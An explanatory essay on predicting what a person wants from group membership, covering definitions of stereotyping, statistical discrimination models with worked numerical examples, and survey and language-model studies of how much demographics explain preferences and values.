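# Using Group Membership to Predict What a Person Wants: Stereotyping and Accurate Prediction

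## What separates a stereotype from a prediction?

Group-based inference of preferences means guessing what a person wants from facts such as age, sex, country or religion. Waiters and shopkeepers do it by eye, advertisers and recommender systems do it with data, and chatbots now do it in conversation. Group membership is often easy to see when tastes and opinions are not, and it gives some information about them. Yet people commonly resent such guesses, even correct ones, and call them stereotypes. The psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists who have written about the practice don't all mean the same thing by "stereotype".

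An AI assistant might have to suggest a restaurant, a film and a news source to a stranger, knowing only that she is a 68-year-old woman who lives in Poland. It might suggest a place that serves pierogi, a historical drama and a national broadcaster's website, and she might be happy with all three. But the same facts would also fit a retired translator of Chinese who eats Sichuan food, watches horror films and reads the foreign press.

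Computer scientists faced this problem long before chatbots. In *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (1979), Elaine Rich described Grundy, a program that recommended novels to readers it had very little information about. Grundy filled the gaps with what Rich called stereotypes. In *Building and Exploiting User Models*, published the same year, Rich conceded that these were "inherently imperfect" but reported that they contributed significantly to useful models of the program's users.

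An assistant that ignored the three facts would still not give neutral suggestions. In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues sent seven chatbots about 120,000 requests for university and neighbourhood suggestions from invented users. Some users stated their race, some only hinted at it, and some gave no clue. When Black, Hispanic and Asian users stated their race, the chatbots suggested places where more people of that race lived or studied. The suggestions changed little when White users stated theirs, because the chatbots' default suggestions already resembled the ones they gave to White users. The study measured only who lives or studies in the suggested places, so it doesn't show whether the changes brought the suggestions closer to what the users would have wanted.

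### Terms

A preference is a taste, a value or an opinion. A person is the best authority on her own preferences, and she can usually correct a wrong guess about them in a sentence. This distinguishes preferences from the traits that research on discrimination mostly studies, such as whether an applicant will do a job well.

The demographic prior is the assistant's estimate of what a person wants when it knows only how preferences vary in her group. This estimate is a range of possible answers, some more likely than others. Individuating information is evidence about her in particular, such as her past orders, an opinion she has stated or an interview with her.

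Group-level accuracy is how well predictions match a group's average or its spread of answers, and individual-level accuracy is how well they match each person's answer. Predictions can be better on one measure and worse on the other. Imagine 100 women with the stranger's profile, of whom 60 would choose a drama and 40 a comedy. One assistant recommends dramas to 60 of them and comedies to the other 40, assigned at random. This matches the group's spread of preferences exactly, and on average it pleases 52 women (36 who prefer dramas and 16 who prefer comedies). Another assistant recommends a drama to everyone, which pleases 60 women even though it badly misrepresents the group's spread of preferences.

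Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Alignment by Stereotyping* that a language model can agree well with human values on average by predicting the centre of each person's group, without tracking the person's own values. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), which tests forecasts of national answers to the World Values Survey, cautions that even a forecast that is accurate for a country on average does not justify stereotyping the people who live there. This caution follows from the same gap between predicting a group's average and predicting an individual's values.

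Two language-model techniques depend on demographic priors. A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as, or for, a person with stated attributes ("answer as a 68-year-old woman from Poland"). Silicon sampling replaces survey respondents with persona-prompted models. *Out of One, Many* (2022) introduced the method, using first-person demographic backstories and GPT-3. Results since then have been mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test on the European Social Survey in which adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, with large variation between items. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), samples from the much newer GPT 5.4 still diverged meaningfully from human ones. The country correlations measure accuracy only for groups, not how often a simulated person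 would make the same choice as the real one.

### Two senses of "stereotype"

In the neutral sense, a stereotype is any belief that links a group with a trait. Erin Beeghly's *Stereotyping as Discrimination* defines stereotyping a group as characterising it as a collective entity, and stereotyping an individual as judging that person by real or apparent group membership. This covers both a shop employee who assumes an elderly customer can't work her new phone and a frightened parent in an emergency room who takes the person in the white coat for a doctor. By this definition, a demographic prior is a stereotype expressed in numbers, and the assistant stereotypes the stranger whenever it uses her age, however good its data.

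In the moralised sense of the word, a stereotype is faulty by definition. Lawrence Blum (2004), in *Stereotypes And Stereotyping*, defines stereotypes as false or misleading generalisations that people hold in a way that makes them largely immune to counterevidence. Someone who holds a stereotype sees the trait where it is absent, overlooks signs of its opposite and thinks the group's members are more alike than they are. Blum acknowledges that other writers use the word neutrally and doesn't say they are simply wrong, but he reserves it for bad generalisations to distinguish them clearly from warranted ones. On his account, the assistant does not stereotype the stranger if its figures are sound and it stops recommending the drama when she says she hates dramas.

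In everyday speech, people usually use "stereotyping" in the moralised sense. "You're stereotyping" is a rebuke, as Beeghly notes in *What is a Stereotype?* (2015). Problems arise when one person in an argument uses the word neutrally and the other doesn't. *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?* (Beeghly, 2021) examines two real quarrels of this kind.

In *Nguyen v. INS* (2001), two United States Supreme Court justices disagreed about whether a true generalisation can be a stereotype. The law at issue made it harder for American fathers than for American mothers to pass on citizenship to a child born abroad outside marriage. The government defended it partly by arguing that mothers are more likely to form close bonds with their children. Justice Kennedy thought this was manifestly true and concluded, "This is not a stereotype." For him, a stereotype had to come from irrational or uncritical thinking.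 Justice O'Connor answered in dissent that gender stereotypes "may hold true for many, even most, individuals" and that the law may forbid reliance on them anyway, so she could accept the statistics and still object to the rule. The disagreement mattered legally because calling the rule a stereotype was a way of calling it discriminatory.

In the other quarrel, the psychologist Lee Jussim, who studies how accurate stereotypes are and defines them neutrally, told his Jewish parents-in-law that the stereotype of Jews as richer on average than other people is accurate. They accused him of anti-Semitism, and the argument lasted nearly an hour. Jussim was talking about an average, while his in-laws, on Beeghly's reading, took stereotypes to be false by nature. Beeghly doesn't think better definitions would have removed every reason to complain, because Jussim considered only the literal content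 of the claim and not how people have used it.

Stereotypes are also ambiguous because most of them are what linguists call generics, sentences such as "older women like historical dramas" that contain no "all", "most" or "some". Beeghly reports a proposal by Ariel Cohen that such sentences have two readings. On the absolute reading, the sentence is true if at least half of the group has the trait. On the relative reading, it is true if the trait is more common inside the group than outside it. Suppose that 30 per cent of older women like historical dramas and 15 per cent of everybody else does. The sentence is then true on the relative reading but false on the absolute one. The higher rate gives the assistant a reason to move dramas up the stranger's list, but no reason to believe that she probably likes them. Blum makes this point against the common saying that stereotypes contain a "kernel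 of truth". A stereotype usually implies that nearly all members of a group have the trait, and a higher rate than in other groups comes nowhere near showing that.

Which sense is better depends partly on what the word is for. Beeghly argues for the neutral one because, if stereotypes are false by definition, anyone with a supporting average can answer the charge of stereotyping, as the government could in *Nguyen*. Katherine Puddifoot (2026), in a *Book Review* of Beeghly's later monograph, points out that under so broad a definition everybody has been stereotyped, which makes it harder to agree whose experience should count when people dispute whether a particular case is wrong. That is a serious difficulty for a theory that relies on such experience to identify the wrong, but less serious for the definition itself. Philosophers have had the same argument over "discrimination". The Stanford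 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Discrimination* describes Benjamin Eidelson's advice to keep the definition separate from the moral inquiry, because otherwise moral judgements slip into the definition without scrutiny. This seems right for guesses about preferences, since data can show whether the guess about the drama is accurate but not whether making it wrongs the stranger.

### Four errors

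Critics who call a guess about someone's preferences "just a stereotype" may have any of four mistakes in mind. The examples are invented.

1. The group average is wrong. The assistant assumes that most women of 68 in Poland get their news from television, when most of them read it online.
2. The difference between groups is exaggerated. Older viewers rate historical dramas half a point higher than younger viewers do, and the assistant puts the gap at three points.
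3. The spread within the group is ignored. The assistant has the average right but treats women of 68 as if they all had that average taste, and it is sure of its guess when it should be unsure.
4. The group gets too much weight against evidence about the person. The stranger has ordered Sichuan food four Fridays in a row, and the assistant keeps proposing pierogi.

An assistant that exaggerates the difference between two groups must be wrong about at least one group's average. But an assistant can also overestimate both averages by the same amount and still get the difference right, or get every average right and ignore how much people within each group vary. All four mistakes presuppose that the assistant has put the person in the right group, and it can get that wrong too. Beeghly describes a camp counsellor who kept calling her six-year-old "he" because the child wore athletic shorts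 and a cap.

Zhong and colleagues measure some of these faults separately. To detect exaggeration, they divide the distance between two groups in a model's answers by the distance between the same groups in human answers. A ratio above 1 means that the model has exaggerated the difference. To detect flattening, the loss of variety among simulated members of a group, they divide the spread of the model's answers within a group by the spread of the human answers. A ratio below 1 is a warning sign. Their main measure is the share of people whose simulated answers are closer to the centre of their group than their real answers are. If a model has received only a demographic profile, a high share does not show the fourth error, neglecting evidence about the person, because the model has no such evidence. A careful human forecaster with the same profile would also guess near the centre to keep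 the expected error small. A test for the fourth error has to supply both the group and the personal evidence, preferably where they point in different directions.

Flattening can be severe even when a user invites the assistant to take the group into account. In the experiment by Kantharuban and colleagues, the neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B suggested to users who said they were Black held 7.8 per cent of the cities' Black population, while those that Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested held over half. These figures are a rough measure of preferences, because where people live also depends on rents and past segregation. But they do show that models given the same kind of request differed greatly in how narrow their suggestions were.

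Beeghly retells a scene from Frantz Fanon that illustrates the fourth error outside computing. A Black man on a train asks another passenger, in fluent French, where the dining car is, and the white passenger replies in pidgin. The white passenger may have meant to insult him. Or he may not have been listening, and his assumption about Black men's French outweighed the French sentence he had just heard.

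### The charge that remains

An assistant could avoid all four errors by using correct averages and gaps, allowing for the variety among women of 68, and giving up the prior as the stranger reveals more about herself. Some philosophers hold that its inference could still wrong her.

When Blum wrote, Latino students had the highest drop-out rate of any major ethnic or racial group in the United States, yet he denies that a teacher may treat a given Latino student as likely to drop out. Part of the reason is that the highest rate can still be low. But Blum also thinks the same figure may justify watching that student more closely for signs of trouble, so for him, whether one may rely on an accurate generalisation depends on what one does with it. He also holds that being seen as an individual is "an important form of acknowledgment of persons". Beeghly quotes this claim in *Failing to Treat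 Persons as Individuals* (2018), then calls the objection that stereotyping fails to treat people as individuals "disarmingly slippery". In *Stereotyping as Discrimination*, she suspects that judging people by their group is rarely just prediction, because ideas about groups include ideas about how their members ought to behave.

Philosophers developed most of these views using cases such as firing, schooling and citizenship, and it is uncertain how well they apply to tastes and opinions. Accounts based on harm give little reason to object to a wrong guess if the only result is one dull film. Accounts based on disrespect might still give a reason, for instance if the assistant relied on the stranger's age and sex when it could easily have asked her what she likes.

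## How does knowing a person's group improve a prediction?

In the 1970s, economists modelled mathematically how employers might judge people partly by their group. Phelps (1972) introduced the idea in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* with the example of a traveller in a strange town who has to choose between eating dinner at the hotel and eating elsewhere. The traveller makes it a rule to eat out without investigating any restaurant first. The hotel would sometimes have been better, but the rule is rational if investigating takes enough time or money and the traveller thinks the hotel is worse at least half the time. An employer uses race or sex in the same way if they believe one group is less qualified on average and find it too expensive to learn about each applicant. This is called statistical discrimination, which means treating people differently because their group is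 evidence about a trait that nobody can observe directly.

The condition that information about the individual is hard to get often doesn't hold for preferences, because an assistant can ask the person what she wants. An employer can't rely on asking applicants about their skill, because they have a motive to exaggerate it.

### The weighted estimate

Phelps put the employer's guess into a short statistical model, which Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, simplified and criticised. It carries over to preferences with new labels. Let q be how much a person likes historical dramas, on a scale centred somewhere around 50. (For the employer, q is skill.) The assistant can't see q. It sees a signal y, such as her rating of one historical drama, where the employer would see a test score:

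y = q + u

Here u is noise, meaning everything that moves the rating apart from her general liking for such films, such as a weak lead actor or a bad evening. It averages zero and has no connection with q. If q and u both follow a bell curve, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is

E[q | y, group] = (1 − w) × group mean + w × y

w = var(q) / (var(q) + var(u))

The left-hand side of the upper line means "the expected value of q, given the signal and the group". Var(q) is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of liking within the group, and var(u) is the variance of the noise. So w, which test theorists call reliability, is the share of the variation in ratings within a group that comes from real differences in liking. With no noise, w is 1 and the group mean drops out of the estimate. If the ratings are nearly all noise, w is close to 0 and the assistant relies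 almost entirely on the demographic prior.

When the assistant has n ratings, y becomes their average and var(u) becomes var(u)/n, so w rises towards 1 as ratings accumulate. This requires the errors to be independent. For example, if a person rates five films with the same irritating actor, the ratings share an error that averaging won't remove.

Nothing in the formula is specific to age, sex or race. Aigner and Cain made a related point against the economist Lester Thurow, who had defined statistical discrimination as judging people by the average characteristics of their group rather than by their own. They asked whether a test score is a person's "own" characteristic or also refers to the group of people with that score. Similarly, when the stranger from Poland gives a drama 80, the assistant moves her from the group of 68-year-old Polish women to the smaller group of those who give dramas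 80. Statistically, individuating information differs from demographic information only in how much it narrows the range of likely answers. There may still be a moral difference between them, but it can't be derived from the formula.

### A worked example

In an invented example with equal numbers of older and younger viewers, the average liking for historical dramas is 60 among older viewers and 50 among younger viewers, with a standard deviation of 15 within each group. The variance within each group is therefore 225. Each group mean is 5 points from the overall mean of 55, which adds a variance of 25, for a total of 250 and an overall standard deviation of 15.8. Group membership explains 25/250, or 10 per cent, of the variance. A randomly chosen older viewer likes historical dramas more than a randomly chosen younger viewer about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the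 groups did not differ.

Knowing a person's group improves the guess about that person only slightly. An assistant that knows nothing guesses 55 for everybody, and its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 15.8 points. If it knows the group, it guesses 60 or 50, and its typical error is 15.0. The table adds ratings whose noise also has a standard deviation of 15.

| Evidence about the person | Typical error, group unknown | Typical error, group known |
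|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 15.8 | 15.0 |
| One rating | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| Five ratings | 6.2 | 6.1 |

The right-hand column is calculated from Aigner and Cain's expression for the remaining variance, var(q) × (1 − w), where w is 0.5 after one rating and 0.83 after five. For the middle column, the assistant treats everybody as one population with a mean of 55 and a variance of 250. A single rating reduces the error far more than knowing the group does. The noise in a rating would need a standard deviation of about 47 for that rating to help as little as the group does here.

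Knowing a person's group multiplies the typical error by the square root of (1 − R²), where R² is the share of variance that the group explains. An R² of 10 per cent reduces the error by about 5 per cent, and an R² of 25 per cent reduces it by about 13 per cent. To halve the error, groups would have to explain 75 per cent of the variance. Only surveys can show how much of the variance in real tastes and opinions they explain.

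These figures can understate how useful the group is, because an assistant often has to choose between options as well as estimate enjoyment. Suppose the alternative to the drama is a comedy that everybody likes at exactly 55. An assistant that knows nothing about the person can achieve an average enjoyment of at most 55. Recommending the drama to older viewers and the comedy to younger ones raises the average by 2.5 points. Perfect knowledge of each person would raise it by 6.3, so knowing the group provides about 40 per cent of the possible gain, even though it cuts the error by only 5 per cent. This is close to the best case for the group, because the comedy's score is exactly halfway between the two groups' mean scores for the drama. If everybody liked the comedy at 70, the assistant would recommend it to both groups, and knowing the group would add nothing. Even in the favourable case,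 knowing one rating from the person raises the average by 4.6 points without the group and by 4.7 with it.

The remaining errors affect some people more than others. Aigner and Cain showed that, for people whose true value is q, the estimate averages (1 − w) × group mean + w × q. An older viewer whose real liking is 60 gets the right estimate on average. An older viewer whose real liking is 90 gets an estimate of 60 from the group alone, which rises on average to 75 after one rating and 85 after five. A younger viewer with the same liking averages only 70 after one rating. So the estimates can be right on average for a group and still be predictably too high or too low for its unusual members, like the retired translator who prefers horror films. Aigner and Cain regarded such unequal treatment within a group as inevitable when information is imperfect.

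### Wrong beliefs about the group

All of this assumes that the assistant has the right figures for the two groups. Aigner and Cain made the same assumption about employers, reasoning that competition would drive firms that kept misjudging their workers out of business. It is less clear that wrong guesses about taste get corrected, since a viewer who sits through a dull film may never report it.

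Exaggerating the gap between groups can quickly cancel the benefit. If the assistant puts the two means at 65 and 45, doubling the real gap, its typical error without ratings goes back up to 15.8, the same as if it ignored the groups. If it exaggerated the gap any further, it would predict better without knowing the viewer's age. The limit of twice the real gap holds for any two groups of equal size, as long as the assistant has the correct midpoint and uses no other evidence.

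Underestimating the variety within a group also harms predictions by making the assistant give too little weight to the person's own answer, since that weight depends on var(q). Suppose the assistant believes that the standard deviation within each group is 7.5 when it is really 15. It then uses a w of 0.2 instead of 0.5, so when an older viewer rates a drama 90, it estimates her liking at 66 instead of 75. Its typical error after one rating is 12.4, which is worse than the 10.9 it would have had without the group. Phelps described the reverse case, in which an employer believes that ability varies more widely among black applicants than among white ones. The employer then gives more weight to a high score from a black applicant because there is less reason to suspect that it was luck.

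### Groups with noisier signals

The formula can treat two groups differently even when their preferences are identical. Phelps also briefly mentioned such a case, in which test scores measure ability with more error for black applicants than for white ones. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical discrimination and statistical informativeness*, stress that group identity can matter here even though it carries no information about the trait by itself, because the employer can use it to judge how far to trust the signal.

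In a version with films, suppose both groups have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. Members of one group have their own streaming accounts, and the noise in their viewing records has a standard deviation of 15. Members of the other group share accounts with their families, which raises the noise to 30. The weight w is 0.5 for people with their own accounts and 0.2 for people who share. If two people's records both point to 80, the assistant estimates 65 for the one with her own account and 56 for the one who shares. If both records point to 20, the estimates are 35 and 44. The formula moves estimates closer to the mean when the records are noisier, whether the records are above or below it.

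In the employer's version, the losses and gains of the group with noisier scores cancel out. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) explains that high scorers in this group earn less than people with the same scores in the other group, while low scorers earn more, so the two groups' average wages are equal. Aigner and Cain concluded that Phelps's model "does not constitute economic discrimination, statistical or otherwise."

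This defence doesn't apply to predicting preferences. A worker whom an employer overrates gets a higher wage, but a viewer gains nothing when an assistant overrates her love of historical dramas. Errors in either direction are bad for her, so they don't cancel out. In the example, the typical error is 10.6 for people with their own accounts and 13.4 for people who share an account, so those who share get worse recommendations even though the two groups have the same tastes.

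A general result from Escudé and colleagues supports this. They adapt a theorem that David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s to firms that assign each worker to the most suitable task and pay her what she is expected to produce there. If two populations have the same skills but one has less informative signals, no firm would pay that population more on average, and some would pay it less. The theorem also applies to an assistant that picks the best film for each user, with films in place of tasks and enjoyment in place of pay. If two groups with the same tastes differ in how informative their records are, the group with the less informative records never gets better-suited recommendations on average, and for some selections of films it gets worse ones. *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (2025) treats the theorem as the special case in which the firm's beliefs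 about the groups are accurate.

The disadvantage is largest for minority tastes. Aigner and Cain considered employers who hire only applicants whose predicted ability clears a threshold. In their extreme example, the test is perfect for white applicants and worthless for black applicants. Half the white applicants clear the threshold and none of the black applicants do, although the two groups are equally able. An assistant with a similar rule might recommend an obscure historical drama only to people whose estimated liking is above 70. About 9 per cent of people actually like such films that much, both among those with their own accounts and among those who share one. The estimate exceeds 70 for about 3 per cent of people with their own accounts, but for only about one in 700 of those who share.

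Caution can make this worse. In another of their models, Aigner and Cain assumed a risk-averse employer, who pays less to workers whose ability is less certain. An assistant that tries hard to avoid bad recommendations would similarly offer safe choices to the people whose preferences it is least able to predict. Aigner and Cain doubted that risk aversion could explain the pay gaps they had in mind, which they put at perhaps 10 to 30 per cent between workers with equal schooling. They concluded that statistical theories probably don't explain most discrimination in labour markets.

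Aigner and Cain proposed better measurement as a remedy. Employers could use tests designed for each group, as they already did when they tested foreign workers in their native language. An assistant could similarly ask a person who shares an account which films she chose herself. Aigner and Cain also noted that a constant bias in the signal is harmless once the employer knows about it. If members of one group rate every film five points lower than their liking would suggest, the assistant can add five points back, but it can't correct an unreliable signal so easily.

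### Taste-based discrimination

Economists usually contrast statistical discrimination with taste-based discrimination, a theory that Gary Becker published in 1957. The "taste" is that of the person who discriminates, not the person whose preferences someone is trying to predict. Becker (1992), in *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, describes employees who refuse to work under a woman even for good pay and customers who prefer not to buy a car from a black salesman. He represented such attitudes by "discrimination coefficients", which enter people's decisions alongside productivity and price.

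A waiter who guesses that an elderly diner wants something mild will bring the hot sauce as soon as she asks for it. Another waiter, who dislikes serving old people, gives her a bad table whatever she orders. More information about the diner changes how the first waiter treats her, but not how the second does. In the model, a perfect signal makes w equal to 1 and removes statistical discrimination, but a distaste for the group would remain. Phelps applied his theory specifically to employers who have no distaste for working with black people or women.

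A single act may not reveal which motive lies behind it. A third possibility is that the waiter is mistaken about what elderly diners like. Aigner and Cain objected to economists who described statistical discrimination as a theory of employers' mistakes, because in the model the employer's beliefs about each group are correct on average. Kenneth Arrow, and later Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury, showed that the theory can include beliefs that become correct because people act on them. Discrimination based on a correct belief can still do harm. Phelps ended his article by warning that discrimination "is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical."

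### Why good guesses vary less than people do

In the worked example, an assistant that knows only a person's group guesses a score of either 60 or 50. These guesses have a standard deviation of 5, compared with 15.8 for people's real preferences. The narrower spread is appropriate because, with so little information, moving a guess away from the group mean would increase its expected error. As the assistant learns more, its guesses spread out, with a standard deviation of 11.7 after one rating and 14.6 after five. Onuchic describes the same effect in hiring, where employers' estimates are more spread out for the group with the more accurate signal.

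Each guess is sensible on its own, but treating the guesses as a picture of the population produces a caricature. They exaggerate neither group's mean and get the 10-point gap between the groups exactly right. However, every older viewer now appears to like historical dramas more than every younger viewer, when this is true for 68 per cent of pairs. Age also appears to explain all of the variance instead of a tenth of it.

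The assistant can simulate a group realistically by drawing each viewer at random from the group's distribution. The drawn values have the right means and spread, but they are bad guesses about particular people. Their typical error is 21.2, which is worse than guessing 55 for everybody. The same trade-off applied to the earlier choice between dramas and comedies for 100 women, where always guessing the more popular option gave 60 correct guesses and random draws gave 52. With two options, the gap is widest when 75 per cent of a group prefer one of them. Always guessing that option is then right 75 per cent of the time, while random draws are right 62.5 per cent.

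Statisticians face this choice when they impute, or fill in, missing survey answers. One method, regression imputation, replaces each missing value with its best prediction. In a simulation reported in *Imputation is not prediction*, this method recreated the missing data more closely than the alternative did, but it gave a biased estimate of the relationship the analyst wanted to measure and a confidence interval that was too narrow. Predicting a person and simulating a population are likewise different tasks, and a system tuned for one will usually look defective when tested on the other. Somebody choosing a film for the stranger should use the best single guess, while a pollster who wants to know how divided older women are should use the random draws.

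### Small groups and people in many groups

So far the assistant has known each group's mean. In practice it has to estimate the mean from a sample, which may be tiny. Suppose a survey includes nine members of some group, their average liking for historical dramas is 70, and the average for the whole population is 55. Taking the 70 at face value puts a lot of trust in nine people, while using 55 throws their answers away. Partial pooling is a compromise that applies the earlier weighting one level up:

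estimated group mean = (1 − v) × overall mean + v × sample mean

v = var(group means) / (var(group means) + var(q)/m)

Here m is the number of people in the sample, and var(group means) measures how much groups differ. The group now takes the place of the individual, and its sample average is the noisy signal. Statisticians call models like this multilevel models because individuals belong to groups, and groups belong to a population.

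If we ignore noise in the survey answers and keep the earlier standard deviations of 5 between group means and 15 within groups, v equals m/(m + 9). For nine people with an average of 70, v is one half and the estimate is 62.5. If the same average came from 100 people, the estimate would be about 68.8. With nine people, the sample average and the overall mean each typically miss the group's true mean by 5 points, while the pooled estimate misses it by 3.5. Pooling improves the prediction for a new member only modestly. The typical error is 15.8 if the assistant uses the raw average of nine people, which is no better than ignoring the group. Partial pooling reduces the error to 15.4, and knowing the group's true mean would reduce it to 15.0.

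Pooling helps prevent caricatures of a group based on a few vivid members, but it also makes small groups that really are unusual look more like everybody else than they are. If a group's true mean is 75, samples of nine will produce pooled estimates that average 65. The estimate also depends on which average the model pulls it towards. For elderly Polish women, pooling towards the average for Poland will give a different estimate than pooling towards the average for the world.

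Everybody belongs to many groups at once, and there are soon too many combinations for the data to cover. With 30 countries, six age bands, two sexes, five religions and four levels of education, there are 7,200 combinations. A survey of 36,000 people would have an average of five respondents in each, and in practice many combinations would have none. A multilevel model estimates each combination by starting with the overall mean, adding an adjustment for each attribute, and adding a further adjustment for the combination itself. It shrinks each adjustment towards zero when there is little data behind it.

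For the stranger, the calculation might start at 55 and add 4 points for her age, 3 for being a woman and 2 for living in Poland, for a total of 64. Suppose nine women in the survey share all three attributes and their average is 70, which is 6 points higher. If the averages for such combinations typically differ from these totals by only 2 points, the extra 6 points get a weight of 4/(4 + 25), or about 0.14, and the estimate rises to 64.8. If the survey had included no such women, the estimate would have stayed at 64. If the stranger then rates a drama 80, and the spread within her combination is still about 15, the original formula gives her own rating a weight of one half and the estimate becomes 72.4.

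Each additional attribute usually improves a prediction less than it would on its own, because attributes overlap. Most people in Poland are Catholic, so an assistant that already knows the stranger's country learns little from finding out that she is Catholic. It would learn more from finding out that she is Buddhist, but the survey will include few Polish Buddhists from whom to estimate her taste in films.

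## How much do groups differ in what they want, and do people judge the differences correctly?

In the worked example, age was assumed to explain 10 per cent of the variance in liking for historical dramas. In surveys of real opinions and values, group membership often explains about that much or less, but groups differ much more on a few subjects, such as religion and sex.

### Judgements about texts

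*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) analysed ten datasets in which several people had rated the same texts. The raters judged, for example, how toxic a tweet was, how polite an email was, or whether a reply on Reddit was ironic. These judgements are not preferences, but like preferences they have no right answer. The datasets also record some facts about each rater, which Hu and Collier call persona variables. All ten include basic demographics such as age or gender, three add attitudes, and one of those three also covers habits such as using news sites.

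Ratings differ partly because some texts are ruder or more toxic than others. To separate this from differences between raters, Hu and Collier fitted a regression with a separate baseline for each text and an effect for each persona variable. Persona variables explained between 0.5 and 10.6 per cent of the total variance in the ratings, and less than 10 per cent in nine of the ten datasets.

These percentages slightly understate how much persona variables matter here. An assistant that recommends a film knows which film it is, so what matters is how well facts about people explain their different reactions to the same thing. The last column of the table shows the variance that persona variables explain as a share of all the variance that the text does not explain, calculated from Hu and Collier's figures for six of the datasets.

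| Judgement | Explained by facts about the rater | Explained by the text | Share of the differences between raters of one text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of an action (volunteers in 87 countries) | 0.5% | 51% | 1% |
| Politeness of an email | 1.4% | 44% | 3% |
| Social bias in a post | 3.1% | 73% | 11% |
| Irony in a reply | 9.1% | 20% | 11% |
| Acceptability of an action (mostly US raters) | 9.7% | 34% | 15% |
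| Toxicity of a comment (largest dataset) | 10.6% | 24% | 14% |

Even explaining 15 per cent of the variance reduces the typical error by only about 8 per cent. The regressions add up the effects of the attributes and ignore combinations, so a more complex model might predict better from the same facts. Still, most of the disagreement about a given text remains unexplained, and Hu and Collier suggest that it reflects, among other things, personality, moral beliefs and experiences that the datasets don't record.

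Single attributes contributed very little. In four of the datasets, Hu and Collier removed one variable at a time and measured how much the regression's explanatory power fell. The largest drop was 2.7 percentage points, for country of residence in the irony data. In the largest toxicity dataset, removing race reduced explanatory power by 2.4 points, while removing age or gender reduced it by about 0.4. These drops understate what each attribute would explain by itself, since the remaining attributes can carry some of the same information.

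Hu and Collier also tested whether persona prompts helped six language models, among them GPT-4 and Llama 2, to predict individual ratings. The prompts helped a little. For irony, persona variables could explain 9 per cent of the variance in ratings, but the prompts increased the variance explained by the models' predictions by an average of only one percentage point. GPT-4, the best model overall, did slightly worse with the prompts on the other three datasets in this test. On one toxicity dataset, the variance explained by Llama 2 70B's predictions rose from 17 to 40 per cent, although facts about the raters explained only 3 per cent. Information about the raters can't plausibly account for so large a gain, so the longer prompt probably helped the model with the task in some other way.

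The study's best-known figure, 81 per cent, comes from a separate test with 600 respondents and 21 questions from the 2012 American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters. The questions covered matters such as same-sex marriage, public spending and the president's handling of the economy. For each question, Hu and Collier measured how much of the variance in answers a regression trained on the real answers could explain from respondents' profiles. They then asked models to predict the answers from the profiles alone, without that training. The predictions of Tulu 2 70B, one of the best models, explained about 81 per cent as much variance as the regression did. On same-sex marriage, for example, the regression explained 33 per cent of the variance, and 81 per cent of that is about 27 per cent. The figure is easy to misread as the share of people the model predicted correctly,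 or as the share of all variance it explained. When the regression explained less than 10 per cent of the variance, the models often explained none.

### Countries and ethnic groups

Comparisons between countries offer more direct evidence about values. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three sets of surveys, the largest of which covered almost 85,000 people in 62 countries. They found that people in different countries agreed more than they disagreed about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere rated values connected with autonomy, close relationships and competence as highly important. Only conformity values varied in a way that made them good candidates for measuring national culture.

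In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) combined 558 studies that used the psychologist Geert Hofstede's value scales, such as "power distance", which measures how far people accept inequality of power. Between 16 and 21 per cent of the variance lay between countries, depending on the scale. These figures make countries look more distinct than they are, because each data point was the average of a study's sample, and averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. Taras and colleagues cite a re-analysis of Hofstede's original survey in which country explained only 1 to 7 per cent of the variance in individual answers. Hofstede's own figure was 4.2 per cent.

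The same problem affects their comparison of country with other groupings. Occupation accounted for about half of the variance in power distance, while age and gender accounted for almost none. But the occupation result describes samples of managers, clerks or students rather than individuals. The gender result is also hard to interpret, because a sample that mixes men and women can show little of any difference between them.

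Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, avoided this difficulty by using individual answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries. The answers came from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. They calculated what share of the variance in each answer lay between countries and then averaged the shares by subject:

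- sexuality, 31 per cent
- religion, 26 per cent
- corruption and migration, 17 per cent each
- economic questions, 13 per cent
- science and technology, 9 per cent.

People's views of the importance of family hardly differed between countries. No question had more variance between countries than within them. By the formula in the previous section, knowing someone's country would reduce the typical error by about 17 per cent for questions about sexuality and by less than 5 per cent for questions about science. Knowing only that the stranger lives in Poland therefore helps an assistant guess her view of sex before marriage more than it helps with her view of new technology, but the assistant should expect to be wrong often on both. The ranking depends on which countries the survey covers. When Palikot and colleagues added many more European countries, the new results correlated at only 0.60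 with the old ones.

Ethnic groups within a country differ less in their values than one might expect. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2017), in *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity*, compared ethnic groups' answers to questions about norms, values and attitudes in 76 countries. The answers varied far more within ethnic groups than between them, and ethnically diverse countries were not generally more diverse in their values. Ethnicity did predict the answers to a statistically significant degree, meaning that the differences between groups were unlikely to be due to chance. But large surveys can detect very small differences, so a statistically significant predictor may still be of little use for guessing what one person values.

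### Why tastes can reveal a group

These findings are hard to reconcile with the everyday sense that you can tell a lot about people from what they buy. In *Coming Apart?*, Bertrand and Kamenica (2023) trained machine-learning models to infer an American's income bracket, education, gender, race or political ideology from what the person bought, watched, did with their time or thought about social issues. In 2016, the iPhone was the brand that best predicted income. Knowing whether someone had one distinguished people in the top quarter of incomes from people in the bottom quarter about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A person's purchases taken together are more predictive than any single product.

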